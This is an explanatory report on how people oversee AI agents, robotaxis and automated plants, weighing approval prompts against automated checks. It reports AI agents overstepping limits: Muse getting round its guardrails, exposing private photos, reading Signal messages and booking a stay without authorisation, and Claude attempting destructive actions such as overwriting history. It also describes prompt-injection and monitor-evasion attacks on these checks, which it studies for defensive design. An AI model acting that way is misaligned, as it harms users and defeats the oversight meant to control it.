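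The user must approve every purchase. For other tasks, she can give a standing permission and choose how long it lasts. A fixed rule for purchases is easier to remember than a threshold, and an attacker can't get around it by splitting a large purchase into many small ones. The drawback is that the system must ask her even about a £3 loaf of bread, which is a waste of her attention by the formula.

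These controls might not have prevented the store-credit mistake. If the customer had given Muse standing permission to write to the shop until the claim was closed, Muse could have sent the acceptance under that permission. Meta says each approval covers only what the user approved, so Sentinel would have had to determine that "chase my refund" did not include "accept credit". Permissions to read, send and pay are easy for software to enforce, but permission to send covers both a harmless email and one that gives up $180.

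### What outsiders have found

Nearly all of this is Meta's own account, and outsiders have tested the system mostly by trying to break it. By 2 November, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid reports of flaws from more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. In one, a malicious web page got Muse to do things that its safeguards should have blocked. In another, a researcher got past the filter that hides one-time codes. Meta says that it fixed both flaws and that its filters now detect the web-page attack and 100 variations of it. However, eWEEK notes that Meta published no independent check of those results and no figure for how often the filters block harmless content.

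*Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Meta took no more than a day to fix the flaw Wardle found in the Mac app. To exploit it, an attacker needed malware already running on the Mac. In late November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described further flaws that, chained together, could let a single malicious page expose a user's conversations. These reports are good evidence that Meta pays people to find flaws and repairs them quickly, but they don't show how often Sentinel stops a harmful action, which a user would need to know to decide how much to delegate.

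Muse has also caused trouble without an attacker. Katie Paul of Reuters reported that, before the launch, an employee asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Reuters later reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* relays one in which an employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. If that is accurate, the rule that every purchase needs approval failed at least once. Meta calls the cases Reuters found "isolated incidents".

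Permissions that work as designed can still give a system access its user doesn't expect. An employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Reuters tested this with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On Android, Muse read Signal messages through the notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshot and accessibility tools that the user had permitted during setup. The iPhone blocked the same requests.

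Meta says that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and Google says that Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications. These statements don't fit well with the employee's claim about the default. But even if Meta and Google are right, a user could easily agree to "notifications" without realising that she was sharing the text of messages from every app on her phone.

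### Following one payment from instruction to receipt

A bank that receives a card payment from an agent can't tell from the card number alone what the customer agreed to. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published with more than 60 partner organisations in September 2025, deals with this through "mandates", digital records signed with a cryptographic key so that others can check who signed them and whether anyone has changed them since. The first version has three kinds: an intent mandate records what the customer wants, a cart mandate records exactly what the shop is selling, and a payment mandate shows the card network and the bank the agent's part in the purchase.

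Suppose the customer tells her agent on Monday to buy a particular washing machine if the price drops to £400 or less by Sunday. The agent restates the request with its limits, which are the model, the maximum price, the expiry date and a requirement that the sale be refundable. She checks this version and signs it on her phone, which creates the intent mandate.

On Thursday a shop cuts the price to £389 while she is asleep. The agent sends the shop her intent mandate, and the shop replies with a signed cart that lists the machine, the price, the delivery charge and the return terms. She would sign the cart herself if she were present, but in her absence the intent mandate authorises the purchase as long as the cart stays within the mandate's limits. The shop can still require her to confirm, for example if it isn't sure which model she meant.

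The payment mandate then goes to the card network and her bank along with the usual payment request. It tells them that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present, so the bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask her for more proof. If the bank approves, the shop takes the £389 and sends a receipt. Should she later dispute the charge, the shop and the bank can compare the cart with what she signed on Monday. (Who must bear the loss is a separate legal question.)

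The signatures prove what she authorised, but not that it was what she needed. If the machine is too wide for her kitchen and she never gave a width, the purchase still fits the mandate. A prompt injection could steer the agent towards a worse shop, though it couldn't make the agent spend more than £400 or buy after Sunday. A payment mandate wouldn't have helped with the coat, because the agent didn't pay anyone when it accepted the credit.

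### Why people widen the limits

Tight limits inconvenience the user every day, while the harm they prevent is rare. With read-only access to email, an agent can notice that a shop hasn't replied about a refund but can't send a reminder. The user can write the email herself, approve each message or let the agent send messages freely, and only the last saves her much work. She is also likely to make this choice when the agent has just stopped halfway through a task, which is when she most wants it to continue.

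For this reason, companies build in ways to relax the limits. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that users of Claude Code can give it lasting permission for routine tasks they trust it to handle. Experienced users turn on full auto-approve about twice as often as new ones. Meta's executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests by reflex, so Muse lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks go ahead. This is consistent with the formula if the company classifies the tasks correctly and the permissions stay narrow.

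*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the best account of how people set limits in practice, based on interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All the developers agreed that agents need constraints, but they differed greatly in how much effort they put into setting them. Some spent a long time on configuration. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of standing instructions, which he considered his most important asset. Others kept the agent's default settings. One of these had seen videos about changing the settings but had never looked into it much.

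Several developers still felt they had little control over the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was partly because the developers mostly gave directions in individual prompts and seldom used standing instructions. Some also worked with agents that another team had set up, and couldn't choose the model. The developers based their prohibitions on failures they had already seen or could imagine, which is a weakness of any list of forbidden actions. For prototypes and demonstrations, some let the agent act without restrictions. That can be sensible when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage.

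Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the study can't show how common each habit is. But the researchers chose experienced developers who used agents regularly, so ordinary households probably configure less and rely on the defaults more. If so, the settings a company ships will be the only limits many people have, and a default that grants access to every notification matters more than a detailed settings page.

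Malcolm advises people to start with limited access and to check whether a permission covers a single task or continues afterwards. The second check is easy to neglect because old permissions cause no trouble until something goes wrong. A user who grants one standing permission a week has 52 after a year if none expires, but only about four at any time if each lasts 30 days. Apple tightened its permission controls for Macs in a test release in November 2026 but left earlier grants in force, so anyone who had already given an agent broad access would have to remove it themselves.

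## Approving actions one at a time

An agent that needs approval for each action does nothing until a person says yes, so her protection depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful actions she refuses. The washing-machine example assumed a rate of 50%, but when Anthropic tested more than a thousand people on a coding agent in 2026, they refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

### Habit and rarity

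People who repeatedly see the same kind of request tend to stop reading it, which psychologists call habituation. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 in which people accepted consent boxes without weighing them when they resembled familiar boilerplate.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same habit in people who review code from AI agents. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Meanwhile, approval of code written by people in the same projects went down, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have been writing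 better code by the end, but the study didn't measure code quality. Yu and colleagues still think habit is the likelier explanation because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less, though reviewers with good reason to trust the agents might do the same.

Dangerous requests are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the searches and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners have the same weakness. High stakes don't remove it, as the title of *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* indicates.

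The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried several remedies, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and giving people feedback, but this also caused more false alarms.

These percentages don't carry over directly to approval prompts, which show one command rather than a cluttered image. But people in both jobs learn that "nothing wrong" is nearly always the right answer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Dangerous actions by an agent may be much rarer.

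### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic wanted to replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts with "auto mode", in which a separate model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company compared the two. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

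Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 commands that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
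|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check and the person together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Adding the person makes little difference because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

This is a vendor's study of its own product, and testers with nothing at stake may click faster than people whose own files are in danger. People did better in two other studies. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests when they saw a conventional prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of errands, and those asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the ones that went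 beyond the task. But half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and 7 of 18 in Yan's should have been refused, a far higher share than people would see in ordinary use.

The difference matters when deciding whether to keep a person involved. If people could refuse 60% of the commands the check let through, the combined catch rate would be about 96%. Anthropic's testers added almost nothing because they were so inattentive, but some reviewers are more attentive.

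### A year of prompts

As an invented example, suppose an agent asks its user to approve 100 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. She would see 36,500 prompts a year, an average of 3.65 of them dangerous. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment to those dangerous prompts.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions let through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3.5 |
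| An average person | 13.6% | 3.2 |
| The automated check | 89.0% | 0.40 |
| The check and an average person | 89.6% | 0.38 |

With the check in place, her answers to the prompts prevent one additional dangerous action every 48 years. If each prompt takes her five seconds, she spends about 51 hours a year on them, or roughly 2,400 hours for each additional dangerous action she stops. At £14.40 an hour, the value used earlier for her time, answering the prompts is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would cost her more than £35,000.

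She could instead review only the actions the check blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 taken from its employees' real sessions. At that rate, the check would block about 146 of her agent's harmless actions in a year, along with about three dangerous ones. She would have three requests a week to read instead of 700, and one in 46 would be dangerous. That is still rare, but over 200 times as common as among the original prompts.

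Yan's study suggests that she might still approve many of them. An automated check sent one group of participants 10 of the 18 actions to approve or reject, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 41% also let it read their recent bank transactions.

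### What people approve at work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company interprets this as a sign that many approve by reflex, but the approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.99%. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer was known.

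Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which is more telling. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, users clearly read the plans and have opinions about them.

Many had also stopped reviewing individual actions before Anthropic changed anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 80 of those reports to users who had let the agent act without prompts. They accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

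Anthropic also studied harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

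These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags sessions of each kind. If it flags auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, perhaps because they run longer, auto mode causes serious harm in a larger share of all sessions. Users also chose their mode, and the data cover only accounts that had agreed to share it. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

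### Attacks on the automated check

Anthropic paid two outside companies to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

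The other company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, though with only 72 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as 4%. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so the result mostly reflects how well the models resist these attacks by themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, which is better evidence that a check helps.

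The programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded to Anthropic's article in a post with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that the check is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that he doesn't see how any check could stop. A software package tells the agent to download some files before running its tests. Each command looks routine, but the program that downloads the files also steals data. He would rather limit what an agent can reach.

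The check can also miss dangerous actions when nobody is attacking the system. Anthropic tested the earlier version on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted while trying to be helpful, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully.

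### From a test to a default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 9to5Mac. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) adds that it stayed optional at first for large organisations and people who use Claude through cloud companies. From version 2.1.283, it is the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

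The August evidence is about Claude Code, as Anthropic notes. Programmers can usually undo what an agent does inside a project, and the planted commands were recognisably dangerous. Errands such as messaging a landlord or accepting store credit involve no suspicious command. The automated check may work just as well on them, but its 89% catch rate is no evidence that it does.

### Is this still human control?

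Meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to act at the moment of decision, so removing the approval prompts doesn't by itself mean losing control. A person who approves by reflex doesn't help the system track human reasons, because she would have approved the opposite action too. The automated check does help, because it compares each action with what the user has written. If she asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate copies of a project's code), the check should block the deletion of branches on a shared server, but it should allow the same command if she names those branches.

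But the check can only track reasons that reach it. In the design Anthropic described, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the check to a bad decision, and the content the agent has read, which could contain hidden instructions. This makes the check harder to fool, but it would have trouble with the coat. If the agent wrote "Yes, we accept your offer, thank you", the check would receive the customer's request for a refund and the agent's reply, but not the shop's email showing that the offer was store credit.

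Manual approval may only appear to satisfy the tracing condition, which requires that someone who understands the system can answer for it. A log shows who clicked, but not whether they understood the action. Most of the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command had probably not taken in what it would do. If the command had been real, they would have been blamed for it even though they had hardly made a decision.

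With an automated check, whether the tracing condition is met depends on how the user came to be using it. Vorwerck (2026) interviews Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers. Kunsman uses auto mode for routine work and checks every action by hand when a session touches live systems, because he would still be responsible for any damage. He knows roughly what the check can miss and has decided where that is acceptable, so he meets the condition better than someone who clicks through prompts all day. A person whose app switched to auto mode in an October update, and who closed the notice without reading it, doesn't meet it. She doesn't know the check's miss rates, and Anthropic's engineers, who do, know nothing about her affairs.

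### Do agents wear out the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents as companies now build them make their users worse at overseeing them. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging every step the agent takes towards it. The agent produces more material than she can read, nearly all of it fine, so she starts to rely on quick impressions, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent. A more reliable agent leaves her still less prepared for the rare case where she has to step in. (They also argue that her skills fade from lack of use.)

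Mitchell and colleagues add that her approvals may make the next agent harder to oversee. If a developer trains an agent using approval as a sign of success, the agent can learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those. They present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened in any product. But it requires only that approval doesn't always reflect good judgment, and Anthropic's experiment shows that it doesn't.

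People may not adapt to approving an agent's actions as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Yu and colleagues also found that experience made reviewers approve more and comment less, which is some evidence against adaptation. Mitchell and colleagues consider better logs and explanations necessary, but these may not be enough, because a person who has stopped reading requests is unlikely to read explanations either.

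Anthropic argued in its February study that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The August experiment strongly supports the company's objection to laws that would require a person to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues would probably not defend constant approvals either, but they and Anthropic disagree about whether people who stop approving each step keep paying attention in some other way.

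Accounts from Anthropic's own customers suggest that people are often not in a position to intervene while their agents work. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. A manager at the health company Garner is pleased that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

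This did not harm the Nuro engineer, because the agent left him three proposed code changes to review in the morning and none took effect before then. Anthropic's view seems right for work that a person reviews before it takes effect, but much weaker for actions that take effect immediately. The customers appear to make about the same distinction. The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's code, and the Garner manager has told auto mode never to approve messages to other people.

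Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to keep overseers alert. A company could give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, or plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether the reviewers notice. Canaries have some support from research on rare targets, where only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Delays have less support, since forcing people to answer slowly did not help. Hardly any of these measures suit a household with one agent and one tired adult, who needs requests she can judge quickly.

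### What makes an approval informative

Many approval prompts don't tell the user what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is inside the script.

A request can look harmless on its own but be harmful because of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

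They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind, who made 12 decisions apiece.

| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
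| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence, for instance that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, seems to have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, results were 7.9 percentage points better with the consequence stated than with the full log, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

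The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, so an agent can reasonably ask this way only a few times a day. But asking less often isn't enough by itself. In Yan's study, a third group set standing rules in advance and saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because people who had banned a kind of action were never asked about it, and because sessions of about 11 minutes were too short for much fatigue. Still, participants in all three groups reported high control, even though 60% of the out-of-task actions went ahead in the standing-rules group, which suggests that users' sense of control is a poor measure of their actual control.

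Reviewing an agent's plan is a good use of the attention that people free up by answering fewer prompts. The customer with the coat might have skimmed a request to send the shop an email, but she could easily have objected to a plan that included "accept any offer worth $180". She would still need protection if the agent departed from its plan. In the Microsoft-led interviews, some software developers treated a plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, though the agent may not follow it.

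*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. It also describes someone who refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A refusal has to constrain what the agent does next. Refusing is also easier when the prompt offers an alternative. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest giving the user several options at important steps instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

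For the coat, such a prompt might read: "The shop offers $180 in store credit, not money. Accepting closes your claim and you can't reverse it. Accept, insist on a refund to your card, or decide later?" Most people could answer that in a few seconds. But software has to distinguish store credit from a refund before it can write the first sentence. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to find such consequences detected 89% of violations in their tests. When a monitor misses one, the user gets a prompt that doesn't mention the problem.

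## Supervising vehicles, robots and groups of agents

When people stop approving a system's actions one at a time, they usually still have to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators of power stations and chemical plants have done this for decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why it is so hard to do well, and most of her argument also applies to driverless cars and software agents.

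### Why the person watching is badly prepared

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator spends nearly all the time watching and acts only when something goes wrong that the equipment can't handle. That is when the operator needs the most skill, but skills fade without use. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, notes that a formerly expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target.

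The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what is happening. People who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, according to research from 1950 cited by Bainbridge. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

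She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thinks the equipment must respond automatically, and that nobody should build a system that can't do this if its failure would be unacceptable.

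### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

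| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects something but never identifies it as a pedestrian | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see the woman | Looking down |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time by braking fully | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a crash is imminent and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
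| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The car in Tempe did not prompt its driver to take over. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking, but people who have stopped paying attention often need longer. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car prompted them and there was no emergency.

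Uber had designed the software to hold off braking partly because of false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. Bainbridge had warned against this arrangement, in which a person must respond to a failure that develops within seconds. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. When a British research centre recreated the crash on a test track, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

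The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a video on her phone and had looked down for nearly a third of the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, calls this ranking inexplicable, since the NTSB also describes how routine trips erode attention, and the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble.

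Green has a point, although streaming a video is a choice, not just a lapse of attention. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half-hour, so the length of the trip explains little, and repetition probably explains more. Uber could have expected the problem and could have detected it with the camera that faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second operator in each car. Afterward, it brought the second operator back, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

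### Cars that ask for advice

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, and nobody watches them continuously from elsewhere. Waymo uses remote assistance, in which the car's software sends a question to a person when it needs help deciding what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the software can use or reject the person's answer. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never driven its cars remotely on American roads, though staff could move a stopped car in rare cases.

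This avoids the worst problems of the Uber arrangement. Helpers don't have to watch for something that almost never happens, and they get regular practice because they answer questions all day. They also have more than two seconds to respond, if the car can wait safely.

The software has to recognise when it needs help, and a remote helper has to understand an unfamiliar street from a few camera views. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper had given it incorrect information. All seven companies the senator questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. One case can't show how often the cars fail to do this, but it shows that the software doesn't always catch a human mistake.

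Connection delays matter much more for remote driving than for remote advice. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, which is unlikely to matter when staff tell a stopped car whether a road is closed. Tesla, which lets its remote staff drive cars at up to 10 mph, gave the senator no figures for delay.

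### How many cars each helper has

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of the helpers work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

These figures give 43 cars per helper, but that includes cars that were parked or charging. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week. If they drove at an average of 15 mph, about 1,600 would have been moving at once on average, or 23 per helper, and more at busy times.

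All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their helpers intervene, but the number of helpers at Waymo sets an upper limit on how much help its cars received. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the helpers were never idle, the average ride received less than 1 minute 50 seconds of help. So people were not secretly driving the cars, but the limit is too loose to show whether a typical ride needs help once or never.

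The fleet has grown since then. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars in September, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, with service in 13 metropolitan areas. If Waymo still had 70 helpers on duty, there would be 51 cars per helper, and it would need 84 helpers to keep the February ratio.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of systems that one person can supervise at the same time. They estimate it with a simple formula:

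N = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can be left alone, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. After helping one system, a person has time for NT/IT other interventions before the first system needs help again, so one person can supervise NT/IT + 1 systems. If a car needs 30 seconds of help after every 20 minutes of driving, one person can supervise 1,200/30 + 1 = 41 cars.

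One helper can support at most 41 cars, because each car needs half a minute of help in every 20.5-minute cycle and 41 cars take up all of the helper's time. If the requests came at perfectly even intervals, no car would have to wait. In practice, two cars will sometimes need help at the same time, and one of them will have to stand still. Sharing a pool of helpers across many cars reduces these waits, but only if the cars get into trouble independently of each other.

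The table shows what happens to a fleet of 1,000 cars when they don't, for example because a storm or a power cut affects all of them.

| Time a car runs alone | Length of each intervention | Cars per helper | Helpers for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 seconds | 41 | 25 |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 5 | 200 |
| 2 minutes | 60 seconds | 3 | 334 |

The last row is there because unusual problems probably also take longer to solve.

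Suppose the company has only its usual 25 helpers when the time between requests drops to two minutes. They can answer 50 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help once every 20 minutes. In that time, a car drives for two minutes, gets help for half a minute and waits for seventeen and a half. At any moment, about 875 cars are standing in the road waiting for an answer, compared with hardly any on a normal day.

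### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sometimes sent requests for a human helper to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood still while they waited.

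In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area during the worst of the power cut. Together, the stops lasted at least 53 hours. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 robotaxis entered the area, so each stopped about twice on average. Several accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), give the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis, more than 1,500.

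After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, someone had to fetch it. SFCTA (2026), the city's transport authority, counts at least 63 such cases. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to put emergency services through to a person within 30 seconds.

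This closely resembles the overload in the formula, though nobody outside Waymo can check how well it fits, because the company's accounts leave out how many requests the cars made and how many helpers were working. The formula also leaves out how the cars affect each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so helpers might have had to free them in a particular order, which someone handling each car as a separate request can't see.

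Waymo has improved its staffing for major incidents, but its main change was to reduce how often the cars request help. Hiring many more helpers would have left most of them with little to do on ordinary days. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, saying that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the formula, this raises NT, which can do far more than adding a few staff. Whether it is safe depends on how often the helpers used to correct the cars at dark junctions, and little is lost if they nearly always approved what the cars proposed.

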